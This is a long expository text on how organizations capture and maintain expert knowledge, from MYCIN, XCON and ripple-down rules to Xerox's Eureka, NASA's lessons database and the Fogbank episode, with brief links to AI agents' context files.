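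MYCIN did well on ordinary cases without the reasons for its rules, but those reasons matter when a case is unusual. Suppose a young child has a dangerous infection and tetracycline is the only drug likely to work. A doctor who knows that the rule against giving tetracycline to young children exists to protect their teeth will break it to save the child's life. A program that has only the rule cannot weigh those harms. Its rule could be the same, with the same certainty factor of 1, if the drug stopped the heart instead of staining teeth.

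Clancey gives another case that the rules did not cover. People in the San Francisco Bay Area once developed meningitis from *Coccidioides*, a fungus found in California's San Joaquin Valley, although they had not been to the valley. Unusual winds had carried the organism to them. A rule that requires travel to the valley does not apply to these patients, but someone who understands that travel matters because it exposes people to the fungus can see that the wind exposed them too.

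The notice on the water plant's control panel has the same weakness, because it doesn't cover a mild morning when the pump is still iced. If it added that ice can jam the alarm's sensor, a reader could work out that the risk depends on ice rather than air temperature. She would still need to know what a faulty restart might damage before deciding what to do about a tank that is about to overflow.

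Writing down reasons also has limits. In 1975 Clancey labeled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) thought a better label would have been "our representations" of what three doctors knew. He had also stopped believing that each rule has one objective justification, since people can argue for or against the same rule as circumstances change. He recommended recording what went wrong when the earlier version of a rule was in use. For the pump, that might be the date somebody trusted the cleared alarm and what the repair cost. Anyone who later considers setting the rule aside needs to know what it was meant to prevent, and can learn that from the record.

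### The dispute over brittleness

Expert systems were brittle. They could do well on the cases their builders had planned for but fail absurdly on cases just outside them. In a 1984 example from the computer scientist John McCarthy, MYCIN would recommend only two weeks of tetracycline for a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient might die of the diarrhea first.

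The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus rejected the idea that expertise consists of rules. He and his brother Stuart argued in *Mind over Machine* (1986) that people follow explicit rules mainly as beginners. A new driver, for example, changes gear at a set speed. With experience, she sees whole situations as similar to ones she has met before and responds without consulting a rule. A knowledge engineer who demands rules from an expert therefore pushes her back to the beginner's level, and she states rules she no longer uses. On this view, adding more rules to a system will never make it an expert.

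The Dreyfus brothers' account is consistent with the physicians who could not justify their own rules and the surgeons who left out most of their decisions when they taught. But MYCIN and PUFF performed at or near a specialist's level using only rules. The brothers may be right about how experts think but wrong to infer that rules can't match the results. A program can reach an expert's conclusions in a different way when a field's inputs are already words or numbers and there are few possible answers. Their argument is stronger where the hard part is recognizing what kind of situation it is, which MYCIN mostly didn't have to do because it had the written summaries.

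Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher, thought the rules in expert systems were fine, but that the systems lacked the general knowledge people fall back on when their specialized knowledge fails. In one of his examples, a program for diagnosing skin disease would conclude that a rusty car had measles, because it had no information that cars don't catch diseases. In 1984 Lenat began Cyc, a project to write general knowledge down. Its staff entered statements in formal logic about matters too obvious for any encyclopedia, such as that people who have died stay dead. He hoped that future expert systems would draw on this store, and that Cyc would eventually contain enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading.

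In 1986 Lenat estimated that building Cyc would take about 350 person-years. By the time he died in 2023, it had taken about 2,000, and Cyc held tens of millions of statements. It had some specialized uses, such as helping researchers at the Cleveland Clinic search patient records. It never learned mostly by itself, and its owners published few tests that outsiders could use to judge it. Cyc's history is strong evidence against supplying common sense by hand, but weaker evidence against Lenat's view that expert systems were brittle because they lacked background knowledge. Nobody showed that a system with enough of that knowledge would still be brittle.

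Language models have since acquired much of that background from ordinary text, without anyone writing it out as rules. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense using sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", in which the reader must work out what "it" refers to. By 2020 models were answering more than 90% of such questions correctly. Some of that success may have come from patterns in the wording, but current models also handle the older examples easily and can explain why a car cannot have measles, why a cholera patient needs fluids at once, and why young children should not normally take tetracycline.

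This largely answers Lenat's objection and somewhat weakens Dreyfus's. The models learned from a vast number of examples, as Dreyfus thought experts do, but most of those examples were written. The models also solve part of Clancey's problem, because an agent can often supply the reason for a rule when textbooks explain it.

An organization's own reasons are usually not in textbooks. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, the coding agent that left out the search template had plenty of general programming knowledge but no access to that project's convention. Similarly, a model can explain that ice jams sensors, but it can't take into account that the sensor on this particular pump sits under a dripping pipe unless someone at the plant tells it or it has some way to look.

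## Keeping an expert system correct after it was built

A note that mentions the dripping pipe above the pump's sensor will become wrong when somebody moves the pipe. Organizations constantly drop products, revise policies and grant exceptions, and an agent's context file goes out of date as easily as a rule base. In a rule base, adding a rule for a new situation can also change what the program does in old ones. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a computer manufacturer, struggled with both problems for years while running XCON, probably the best-known commercial expert system.

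### Configuring computers at DEC

DEC let customers choose almost every part of a VAX minicomputer, so most orders were one of a kind. Some lacked essential parts or combined parts that would not work together. Employees called technical editors checked each order and drew diagrams for the technicians who assembled the machine. DEC had tried several times to automate this work with ordinary programs and failed. In December 1978 John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University began building an expert system to do it, which he called R1 and DEC later renamed XCON.

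The VAX-11/780 had about 420 possible components, each with around eight properties that affected where it could go. *R1* (McDermott, 1980) reports that much of the knowledge of how they fitted together was not written down anywhere. One constraint concerned the frames that held circuit boards. A nine-slot frame could usually replace two four-slot frames, but not the second and third in a box, because those two drew power from different regulators and all the boards in one frame had to use the same regulator. If DEC had redesigned the power supply, a rule that stated only the exception would have kept rejecting good layouts, and maintainers could not have told from the rule that the reason for it no longer applied.

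In April 1979, McDermott's prototype of R1 had about 250 rules and could configure simple orders. He then showed its output for harder orders to DEC's experts, and each mistake they found led to several new rules. By September, R1 had about 750 rules. McDermott remarks in *The Formative Years* that R1 needed twice as much knowledge for special situations as for the basic task.

That autumn six experts checked R1's output for the 50 most recent orders. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and only two were at the level of detail that human editors would have worked out. DEC began using the program in January 1980 and expected it to configure at least 90% of orders correctly soon after. But from May to December, staff at the assembly plants filed problem reports on about 40% of orders.

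The reports had five causes, in roughly equal shares: a wrong component description, a wrong rule, a missing rule, a mistake in the input, and a misunderstanding by the person reporting. The rules were at fault in about two-fifths of the reports, or around 16% of orders. McDermott attributed the problems to R1 having processed only a tiny fraction of the orders that customers could place. The 50-order test was careful but too small to show how many unusual orders would arrive in a year.

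Performance improved as DEC corrected the rules. By 1986 the system had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy and saved DEC an estimated $25 million a year, according to a Middlesex University lecture page, *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*. *Expert Systems: Perils and Promise* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) says that it configured over 97% of VAX-11 orders, and that it saved money because customers paid only once their machines were working, so a missing part delayed payment as well as delivery.

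### Why the rule base kept growing

McDermott gives the number of rules up to the end of 1980. KubeDojo's *The Rule-Based Fortune* gives a count for 1983, taken from a retrospective McDermott wrote with Judith Bachant of DEC. The last count comes from *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987).

| Date | Rules | State of the system | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
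| April 1979 | 250 | Prototype for simple orders | McDermott |
| September 1979 | 750 | Version that DEC tested on 50 orders | McDermott |
| June 1980 | 500 | After a complete rewrite | McDermott |
| December 1980 | 850 | In use at all of DEC's US assembly plants | McDermott |
| November 1983 | 3,300 | Able to configure every DEC system with significant sales | KubeDojo |
| 1987 | 6,200 | About half the rules changing each year | Soloway and colleagues |

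Only about 100 of the 350 rules added in the second half of 1980 filled gaps that the problem reports had exposed. The others gave R1 new things to do. About 50 of these followed a complaint from a plant manager in July. One of R1's main purposes was to add any missing parts to an order. But about a fifth of orders were incomplete, and plant staff assembled what they could of these and asked the customer about the rest, so they couldn't use a diagram that included parts nobody had ordered. The developers had interviewed configuration experts for over a year without learning how the plants handled incomplete orders, and found out only because somebody tried to use the output.

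Bobrow and colleagues classify a longer run of 2,500 added rules. Slightly under 40% made major refinements to existing knowledge and another 10% made minor ones. About 35% covered new types of computer, and about 15% extended the job to tasks such as laying out cables. So even with perfect interviews at the start, DEC would have had to write about half of these rules later, because its products and its demands on the system had changed.

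DEC also had to revise old rules. Wright (1993) calls the effort of keeping the rules current, consistent and valid R1's most serious drawback, and cites a DEC estimate that 40–50% of its product knowledge changed each year. If half of 6,200 rules change in a year, that means revising about 60 a week.

This work took far more labor than the original program. McDermott and his helpers produced the version that passed the 1979 test in less than one person-year, but Bobrow and colleagues estimated that turning it into XCON took more than 50. They still judged the upkeep well worth its cost, although DEC had nearly cancelled the project three times, partly because managers expected an "expert" system to be expert from the start.

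Maintainers needed training too. *R1 And Beyond*, by Stephen Polit, who worked at DEC, describes a maintenance group made up mostly of engineers with no background in AI, none of whom knew the programming language. They needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could take over. DEC later set up a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship for future maintainers of such systems. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

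### Why the rules became hard to change

In 1980 McDermott wrote that refining and extending a system like R1 was "quite easy". Each rule stated the conditions under which it applied, so a developer could add one without editing the rest. But R1's programming language, OPS, compared every rule with the current situation at each step. If two rules applied and one used all the other's facts plus some more, OPS chose the more specific one. A new rule could therefore stop an old one from taking effect, and a developer could not tell this from reading the old rule.

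Suppose the water plant had a rule to restart the pump when the alarm clears, and a more specific one to call maintenance first if the air is below freezing. Someone worried about flooding then adds a rule to restart at once if the alarm has cleared and the tank is nearly full. If the alarm clears on a freezing morning when the tank is nearly full, both specific rules apply. Neither rule's conditions include all of the other's, so the program has to choose between them on some basis other than specificity. The author of the flooding rule may never have read the one about freezing air.

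R1 also accumulated rules that it didn't need. When a new version of OPS came out in 1980, McDermott and three colleagues spent about four person-months rewriting the program rather than translating it, which cut it from 750 rules to 500. They dropped about 100 rules that checked whether a subtask was finished, and another 50 that the new version of OPS made unnecessary. They removed about 150 more by merging duplicates, replacing groups of narrow rules with general ones, and simplifying the method. They also added about 50 rules. Half of these replaced two subtasks that McDermott had written as fixed procedures because the experts insisted, wrongly, that they had told him everything relevant.

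McDermott concluded that developers have to add this kind of knowledge bit by bit, because experts remember much of it only when they see a mistake. He also concluded that adding it this way tends to make the rules convoluted, and he expected R1 to need at least one more rewrite.

Soloway and colleagues report that by 1987 XCON still performed satisfactorily but was getting harder to change. DEC was writing a successor in RIME ("R1's Implicit Made Explicit"), a new rule language designed to make maintenance easier. The order of XCON's steps depended on details of the rules' conditions and on how OPS chose between rules. RIME required developers to state each rule's role, such as proposing a next step, ruling one out, choosing among the proposals or carrying out the choice. A maintainer could then look for conflicts among the rules that proposed steps for one subtask, instead of searching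 thousands of rules. Bachant (1988) presented RIME as preliminary work toward a tool for acquiring knowledge.

Soloway and colleagues assessed the new version's potential while DEC was still writing it, so their evidence is weaker than evidence from several years of upkeep. In any case, RIME could help only with finding and changing the right rule. DEC's products would change just as fast, and someone would still have to notice each change and know what it meant for the configuration.

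### Ripple-down rules

Paul Compton and Bob Jansen found a different answer in a medical laboratory. From 1984 the Garvan Institute in Sydney used an expert system called GARVAN-ES1 to add clinical comments that helped family doctors interpret biochemistry reports. It was one of the first four medical expert systems in routine use, and its developers maintained it continuously for at least five years. *Ripple down rules* (Compton, Edwards and colleagues, 1992) points out that medical expert systems had done best with laboratory reports, but that acquiring and maintaining knowledge were major problems even there.

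While maintaining the system, Compton and Jansen noticed that experts asked about a conclusion gave a justification suited to the case at hand rather than explaining how they had reached it. Clancey reached a similar view of MYCIN's rules. According to *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009), Compton and Jansen concluded from this that developers should ask experts to correct the program's mistakes on real cases, rather than to supply rules that hold everywhere. The program should then apply each correction only in the context where the mistake occurred.

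The program starts with a default rule that always applies. Each later rule can have an "except" rule and an "if not" rule attached to it. If the later rule's conditions are true, the program tests the "except" rule next, and if they are false, it tests the "if not" rule. It continues until there is no attached rule to test, then gives the conclusion of the last rule whose conditions were true.

If the expert disagrees, she enters the right conclusion. She then picks one or more features of the new case that were absent from the case stored with the rule that gave the wrong conclusion. The program makes these features the conditions of a new rule and attaches that rule where the path ended. It also stores the new case with the new rule. Compton and Jansen call this stored case a cornerstone case. In the pure form of the method, nobody edits or deletes an old rule.

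### Three corrections to the pump rule

Suppose the water plant builds such a program for mornings when the pump's alarm has cleared. The default, rule 0, is the manual's instruction to restart, and its stored case is a mild morning with no ice and a low tank. The veteran checks the program's advice and corrects it three times.

| Morning | Program's advice | Veteran's correction | Feature she picks |
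|---|---|---|---|
| Air below freezing, pump housing iced, tank low | Restart (rule 0) | Call maintenance first | Air below freezing |
| Air mild, pump housing iced, tank low | Restart (rule 0) | Call maintenance first | Housing iced |
| Air below freezing, pump housing iced, tank about to overflow, maintenance not answering | Call maintenance first (rule 1) | Restart and stay with the pump | Tank about to overflow and maintenance not answering |

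The first correction becomes rule 1, an exception to rule 0. On the second morning rule 1 is false because the air is mild, so rule 2 goes on its "if not" branch. On the third morning rule 1 is true but gives advice that the veteran rejects, because she thinks a flood would be worse than a damaged pump. Rule 3 is therefore an exception to rule 1:

```
Rule 0: always -> restart
  except rule 1: air below freezing -> call maintenance first
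    except rule 3: tank about to overflow and
                   maintenance not answering -> restart and stay with the pump
  if not rule 1, rule 2: housing iced -> call maintenance first
```

Rule 3 cannot affect mild mornings, because the program reaches it only when rule 1 is true. It also cannot change the advice for the first morning, because the veteran had to pick a condition that was false that morning. She has protected her earlier correction without having to remember it or read the other rules. The protection covers only stored cases, so a new exception may still give wrong advice for a past morning that the program handled correctly but nobody saved.

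Suppose a fourth morning is mild, the housing is iced, the tank is about to overflow and maintenance does not answer. Rule 1's condition is false and rule 2's is true, so the program advises calling maintenance. The veteran already dealt with this problem in rule 3, but only for freezing air, so she has to enter the same correction again as an exception to rule 2.

If she had picked the ice instead of the air temperature on the first morning, the program would have been right on the second, and a single overflow rule would have covered both the third and the fourth. The number of corrections the program needs depends on the order of the cases and on how well the expert chooses the feature. The program checks that the feature separates the two cases, but not that it is relevant, so it would have accepted "Tuesday" if the third morning had been a Tuesday and the first had not.

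The veteran can also pick only features in the case record. If nobody records the sound of the motor, she can reject the program's advice because of that sound but can't give it as the reason. She would have to pick something else that happened to differ, and the resulting rule would fit that case but might be wrong for the next one. A knowledge engineer therefore still helps at the start, by deciding with the expert what to record about each case.

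### Use in pathology laboratories

The first ripple-down system in routine use was PEIRS, which a pathology laboratory adopted around 1990. Like GARVAN-ES1, it added comments to test reports. Pathologists checked its comments as part of their normal work and added rules themselves when they disagreed. A commercial successor, Labwizard, had processed about 30 million patient reports by the time of Richards's review, and 14 laboratories had built about 100 knowledge bases with it.

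An expert using Labwizard needs about a minute to add a rule. Richards takes this figure from a 2006 paper by Compton and others, so it comes from the method's developers. The more important claim is that this time does not increase as the knowledge base grows, even to thousands of rules. In a conventional system, additions take longer as rules accumulate, because someone has to check that each new rule does not conflict with the existing ones.

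If each change took a minute, one person could enter all of XCON's yearly changes in little more than a week of full-time work. But XCON's task was harder than commenting on laboratory reports. A laboratory report arrives complete, and a pathologist can tell at a glance whether a comment fits it. XCON assembled about 90 components step by step, so an expert who saw a bad cabinet layout might have had to trace it back through hundreds of earlier decisions. Richards notes that researchers later extended ripple-down rules to configuration, but the evidence that they take little time and effort to maintain comes from laboratories.

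### Repeated rules and unfamiliar cases

The original method allows only one conclusion per case. If the veteran also wanted a conclusion about whether to log the fault, she would have to write combined conclusions such as "call maintenance and log it", and repeat the logging part in many rules. A later version tests every exception that applies and can give several conclusions for one case. This version can also cause repetition, because several rules can give the same wrong conclusion and the expert has to correct each one. Commercial versions copy the correction to the other rules automatically. Richards reports that experts usually arrive at a precise enough rule after two or three cases, so repetition has not been a serious problem in practice.

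Attempts to remove the repetition brought back some of the earlier problems with unintended changes. One version let experts define a concept once and use it in many rules. This saves work, but changing the concept later can alter conclusions the expert was not thinking about. Keeping each correction local therefore requires some duplication.

The method also depends on someone checking the program's conclusions, because an unnoticed error never leads to a new rule. Checking every report takes time, and people become careless when nearly all of them are right. Compton's colleague Glenn Edwards tried having the program record the values that were acceptable for each conclusion and warn the pathologist when a new case fell outside them. The warnings needed their own filters, for example to stop the program from checking the stage of the ovulatory cycle in a male patient. *Knowledge based systems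 that have some idea of their limits* also aims to have a program ask for help when a case is beyond its competence. On the mild morning with the iced pump, a program with such a record could have warned that the veteran had never accepted a restart with ice on the housing. This would have covered one part of operational judgment, knowing when to ask, without any rule about ice.

Researchers have also used ripple-down rules for skills that people cannot easily describe. In 1997 Shiraz and Sammut used them to collect rules for flying a simulated aircraft, with separate sets for the elevator, flaps, roll and throttle. Much of this knowledge is tacit, so interviews capture it poorly, but an operator can watch the program fly and correct its mistakes. The resulting rules refer to recorded values such as the aircraft's state, and may have little to do with what a pilot relies on. They can still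 reproduce some of what the pilot does, just as the bread machine reproduced the baker's stretch.

### What became of the early commercial systems

Few expert systems lasted long enough to develop the problems XCON had. In 1987 Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal, in *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support*, described theirs as one of very few rule-based systems that had ever gone into operation. For *Early Expert Systems: Where Are They Now?* (1995), Grandon Gill conducted a telephone survey about the first wave of commercial systems, built in the early and mid-1980s. He found that most of them fell into disuse or were abandoned between 1987 and 1992, and that only about a third continued to thrive.

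Gill found that most of the short-lived systems failed mainly for managerial reasons, not technical or economic ones: users did not accept the system, the company could not keep its developers, the handover from development to maintenance went badly, or priorities changed.

Managerial and technical causes overlap, however. A company that loses its only developer has a staffing problem, but it loses the use of the system only if nobody else can understand the rules. DEC went through the same kind of handover with XCON, but it had a year of help from the university that built the system, a dedicated group of maintainers and enough savings to justify the expense. A company with a smaller system and only one developer still depended on that person's knowledge, even though it had built the system to preserve an expert's. It had little chance of managing a similar handover when the developer left.

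## What organizations learned about experts who leave

Most organizations never built an expert system. When an experienced employee was about to leave, they interviewed her, asked her to write down what she knew, or had a successor work beside her for a while. These methods pass on different kinds of knowledge.

In an exit interview, a departing employee describes what her successor will need to know. This suits undocumented knowledge, such as which supplier still stocks an old part or why a certain valve stays open. But she has to remember these things in a meeting room, without a current problem to remind her. The surgeons in the neck-operation study described only two-thirds of the steps even under skilled questioning, so a personnel officer with a standard form will probably learn less.

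In a lessons-learned database, staff write up what went well or badly on a project so that strangers can search for it later. The reader gets the lesson as the writer understood it and usually can't ask what the writer meant.

A community of practice is a group of people who do the same kind of work and share problems and solutions. "Knowledge Diffusion through 'Strategic Communities'" (*MIT Sloan Management Review*) describes one among computer support staff at Xerox, whose members produced tested solutions and handled problems that had no standard form. Because several members know each solution, the organization loses less when one of them leaves, but this doesn't help with a job that only one person does.

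Job overlap has the successor work beside the expert before she leaves. He can see what she does without her having to describe it, but only in situations that arise during the overlap. If the veteran at the water plant trains her replacement from May to August, they won't face a cold morning together. Mentoring lasts longer, often for years, and the mentor can correct decisions the learner makes himself. The mentor is then responding to a particular mistake, which is also how MOLE got the steel expert to remember exceptions.

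Overlap and mentoring take up two people's time, so organizations need some way to decide who should get them.

### Scoring the risk of losing knowledge

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a US government-owned power company, scored each employee on how soon they were likely to retire and how hard they would be to replace, then multiplied the two numbers. TVA called these the retirement factor and the position risk factor in slides posted by the physics institute ICTP. The journal article *Risk management of knowledge loss in nuclear industry organisations* (Boyles, Kirschnick and colleagues, 2009) presented the method; Boyles had worked at TVA for 26 years. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) recommends nearly the same score, but counts any expected departure, not just retirement. The South African utility Eskom still uses such a matrix, according to its *Nuclear Engineering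 Knowledge Management Standard* (2024).

The criteria below come from the IAEA's *Knowledge Loss Risk Management in Nuclear Organizations*, published in 2017.

| Score | Expected departure | Knowledge the position requires |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | This calendar year or next fiscal year | Critical, unique and undocumented; 3–5 years to train; no ready replacement |
| 4 | Third calendar year from now | Critical; some documents, or some people at other sites know it; 2–4 years to train |
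| 3 | Fourth calendar year | Important; documents exist or colleagues know it; 1–2 years to train |
| 2 | Fifth calendar year | Covered by clear, current procedures; under a year to train |
| 1 | Sixth calendar year or later | Common; recruits already have it |

Suppose the veteran at the water plant retires in ten months, which gives her a 5 for departure. Nobody else can tell when a cleared alarm is false, and a replacement would need several winters to learn, so her position also gets a 5. Her total is 5 × 5 = 25, the maximum. For totals of 20 or more, the IAEA calls for immediate action: a retention plan with due dates, specific training, and time for the replacement to shadow her. For totals from 10 to 15, it calls only for looking ahead to how the organization will fill the position.

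The plant's payroll clerk, who leaves next month, scores 5 for departure date and 1 for position, which multiply to 5. An electrician whose knowledge is as rare as the veteran's but who expects to stay for ten years gets the same result (1 × 5), although losing the electrician in an accident would be far worse. The IAEA therefore recommends a retention plan for anyone whose position scores 5, whatever the expected departure date. It also warns that managers tend to give high position scores to people who simply perform well, and asks the whole management team to review the ratings.

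The score has a weakness that the IAEA does not discuss. If the veteran writes a thorough manual, her manager could argue that documents exist and lower her position score to 3. That would bring her total down to 15, too low to require a retention plan, even though nobody else has learned to hear the fault in the motor.

Retention plans often include an interview by someone trained in elicitation, who works through a questionnaire about equipment, people, suppliers and how the expert recognizes problems. The IAEA suggests judging the program by figures such as the number of interviews, the number of visits to the knowledge database, and whether the organization has carried out more than 80% of its plans. None of these figures measures whether the successor can do the job. A plant could test this by giving the successor difficult cases while the expert is still there to judge the answers.

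### When documents were not enough

In the early 1970s Harry Collins studied how British laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a powerful gas laser that a Canadian defense laboratory had announced in 1970. He found that no laboratory got one working from written sources alone or with help from a go-between who had not built one. The successful laboratories had all been in personal contact with people who had a working laser, and some laboratories failed even with that help.

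Early builders of the laser did not realize that the lead between a capacitor and an electrode had to be short. A visitor who copied the layout of a working laser got this right without knowing that it mattered. Someone working from a circuit diagram could easily get it wrong, because the diagram does not show how long the wires are. Neither the expert nor the visitor knew about the requirement, so neither could have mentioned it in an interview.

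Collins studied only a few laboratories, and those that arranged visits may have been more determined to succeed. His evidence also concerns a new device. Once builders understood why the wire had to be short, they could write the requirement down, and later builders had less need to visit.

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied Collins's idea to nuclear weapons in a 1995 article. They interviewed American weapons designers, who said that computer models only approximated an explosion and that learning to judge when to trust the models took years of work on real designs and tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if design work stopped and the designers retired without training successors, nuclear weapons would be partly "uninvented", and a country that wanted them again would have to reinvent some of the work rather than just copy it.

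MacKenzie and Spinardi drew part of their evidence from history. Soviet spies had obtained a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb by 1945, but the Soviet Union did not test its copy until 1949. Britain had sent scientists to work on the American bomb, yet it still needed more than five years to get from its decision to build one, in January 1947, to its first test, in October 1952. These delays are weak evidence about design knowledge, because both countries also had to build the industry that made the plutonium. The designers also had an interest in describing their judgment as irreplaceable. MacKenzie and Spinardi claimed only that knowledge would be partly lost, since anyone starting again would know that a bomb was possible and roughly how it worked.

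The United States lost its ability to make plutonium pits, the cores of its warheads, when the Rocky Flats plant closed in 1989, according to *Nuclear Weapons* (2008), a Government Accountability Office audit. In 1996 the government told Los Alamos National Laboratory to restore that ability on a small scale, and Los Alamos made its first pit for the stockpile in 2007. Rocky Flats had documented its work throughout, and Coggeshall's *Raiders of the Lost Archive* (2020) describes hundreds of boxes of its laboratory notebooks, welding procedures and drawings, so poor records do not explain why this took eleven years. Los Alamos also needed equipment and safety approvals, so nobody can say how much of the delay came from missing skill.

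### The impurity in Fogbank

Fogbank is a secret material used in some American nuclear warheads, including the W76. The government stopped making it and decided in the early 1990s to dismantle the plant. In 2000 it needed more Fogbank to refurbish the W76. By then, most of the people who had made it "were no longer available", according to a 2009 Los Alamos article quoted in The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes That's So Secret Nobody Can*. Their successors reconstructed the process from historical records and built a new plant.

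In 2007 the people trying to remake Fogbank had a process that seemed to work, but the product failed its final tests, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War*. The Los Alamos article "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained" (the title given in Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile*) attributes the failure to a missing impurity. Fogbank needed the impurity to perform properly, and one of the original raw materials had contained it, but modern cleaning methods removed it. The original makers had not known that their product depended on it.

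An editorial in MSDN Magazine (2016), a journal for programmers, uses Fogbank as an example of what even expensive documentation can miss. The documentation did miss the impurity, but an exit interview or a mentor would have missed it too, because nobody knew about it. The old plant had preserved it by routinely buying the same material and cleaning it in the same way, not through undocumented or tacit knowledge in the usual sense. If production had never stopped, the new cleaning method would probably have caused a sudden drop in quality, and workers could have connected the two. Detailed records of the raw material's composition would also have helped, even though whoever kept them would not have known which entry mattered.

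How much knowledge the government lost is in dispute. GAO concluded that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the weapons plants, had kept few records from the 1980s and had lost nearly all its expert staff. NNSA denied this in a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). It said it had never lost the recipe but conceded that retirements had made the work harder.

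Poor management also contributed. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) attributes $69 million in extra costs and a delay of at least a year to it. NNSA had recognized early that it lacked the expertise, and planned to build the new plant in good time, practice in an existing pilot plant and consider a substitute material. It opened the new plant about a year late, did not use the pilot plant as planned, and developed the substitute late. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that the audit shows bad management rather than a lack of expertise. The two explanations are compatible, because missing knowledge made trial runs necessary and NNSA skipped most of those that might have exposed the problem before production began.

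### Repair stories at Xerox

*Talking about Machines* (1996) describes the work of Xerox photocopier repair technicians, whom the anthropologist Julian Orr followed in the 1980s. Xerox gave them manuals that led from an error code through a series of tests to a repair. The manuals worked for faults their writers had foreseen. For other faults, technicians relied on stories they told one another over breakfast or beside a broken machine. In one story, two technicians spent about four hours on an error code that pointed to the power supply, when the cause was a failed part elsewhere in the copier.

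Besides the correct repair, a technician who has heard that story knows how the fault can be mistaken for another, what the others tried, and why they believed the code for so long. A rule that links the code to the part leaves out this context, much as MYCIN's rules left out the reasons behind them.

According to Whalen and Bobrow's *Communal knowledge sharing* (2011), Xerox researchers first built an expert system that ran on technicians' laptops and diagnosed faults. When they watched technicians at work, they found that the manual already covered the known problems. Technicians needed help with problems that had no standard solution, which they often solved by inventing a fix. The researchers therefore built Eureka, a database in which technicians recorded their own discoveries as short tips.

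In Xerox's Eureka system, a tip gave a symptom, its cause and a fix. Experienced technicians checked each tip before it reached everyone. *Xerox's Eureka 20-Year-Old Knowledge Management Platform Still Performs* (ServiceMax, 2016) describes this vetting as crucial to technicians' trust in the system. Bobrow and Whalen (2002) explain that each tip carried its author's name and that Xerox did not pay for tips. The technicians preferred recognition, and payment might have encouraged people to submit many poor tips.

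Recognition mattered because technicians had a reason not to share what they knew. *Xerox's Field Techs Share Tips Globally* (destinationCRM) reports that Xerox judged each district's performance against the others, and technicians said they did not want to share. But they kept telling repair stories, which suggested that they did want to. Eureka let them show off to colleagues around the world.

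destinationCRM puts the savings from a 1995 pilot in France at an average of 5% of a technician's time when Eureka was used for a diagnosis, and 5% of spending on parts. Xerox handled more than a million service calls a month, so savings of that size would add up quickly. Some of them were much larger. In a case from KMWorld's *Eureka! Xerox discovers way to grow community knowledge*, technicians in Brazil were about to replace a customer's $40,000 color copier when they found a Canadian tip to change a 90-cent connector, which fixed it. ServiceMax gives Xerox's estimate of the total as more than $100 million. That is the company's own figure, and ServiceMax sells software to repair businesses, so the French percentages are a safer guide.

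The Eureka database worked very well for passing on undocumented knowledge. The Canadian technician could say exactly what to replace, and the Brazilians were trained to find the connector and could test the tip within minutes. Nobody had to learn from the database how to investigate a fault that no colleague had solved.

### NASA's lessons-learned database

NASA has had a searchable database of lessons from its projects since the mid-1990s. NASA had clear rules in favor of using the database, but two audits ten years apart found that managers mostly did not.

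GAO's *NASA*, published in 2002, surveyed the agency's program and project managers and received 115 usable replies, a response rate of 60%. Only 23% of managers had submitted a lesson in the previous two years, and 27% had not heard of the agency's lessons database before the survey. The database held more than 900 lessons, and one official said reading through them took about two weeks. NASA checked each lesson before adding it but never reviewed it again, so outdated lessons stayed in the database. The agency counted searches but not how often people applied what they found.

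Some managers also had no time set aside to contribute, and several feared that admitting a mistake would damage their careers. When GAO asked how NASA could learn better, the managers' first choice was mentoring.

NASA then improved the search function and let staff submit lessons in more formats. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Review of NASA's Lessons Learned Information System* (2012) found that these changes had made little difference. The auditors surveyed 28 managers of missions launched between 2005 and 2011. Sixteen had used the database, 12 had contributed to it, and only six found it useful. One manager found nothing useful in it but was glad to be "able to say that we had checked this box".

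Funding explains little of this. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory received $70,000 for the work over three years and contributed 35 lessons, while the Glenn Research Center received about $470,000 and contributed five, although some of Glenn's money paid for agency-wide activities. Timing probably mattered more. From 2007, NASA's rules required managers to record lessons only when a project closed. By then, the manager who made the early decisions had often moved on, and the rest of the team was about to disperse.

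NASA and Xerox both had a database, expert reviewers and a search function. But Xerox's technicians repaired thousands of machines of the same models, so a fix from Canada was likely to work in Brazil. NASA's managers often ran one-of-a-kind missions, and some said that the lessons came from projects too different from theirs. A technician could also test a tip the same day, whereas a manager might not learn for years, if ever, whether a lesson had helped. These differences will matter to anyone who builds a searchable store for agents, because better search can't make a lesson apply to a project that is too different from the one it came from.

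### Unwilling or unable to learn

When knowledge fails to spread, managers usually blame motivation, saying that experts hoard what they know or that their colleagues reject anything they did not invent. In *Exploring Internal Stickiness*, Szulanski (1996) tested that explanation on 122 attempts to transfer a practice between units of the same company. The eight companies studied included AT&T Paradyne, Chevron and Rank Xerox. The 38 practices ranged from software development procedures to accounting methods, and each needed the coordinated work of many people.

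For each transfer, Szulanski sent questionnaires to the unit that had the practice, the unit that was adopting it and a third party, and 271 came back. The questionnaires measured nine possible barriers and how difficult the transfer had been at each stage, including missed deadlines and unexpected problems. He then used canonical correlation, a statistical method that finds the weighted mix of barriers and the weighted mix of difficulties that correlate most strongly. The correlation was 0.87. Barriers with larger weights contributed more to it.

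| Barrier | Weight |
|---|---|
| Recipient lacks the background to absorb the practice | 0.53 |
| Nobody fully understands why the practice works | 0.34 |
| Source and recipient have a distant or difficult relationship | 0.33 |
| Recipient lacks motivation | 0.18 |
| Organization gives little support to transfers | 0.10 |
| Practice is unproven | 0.09 |
| Recipient does not see the source as reliable | 0.09 |
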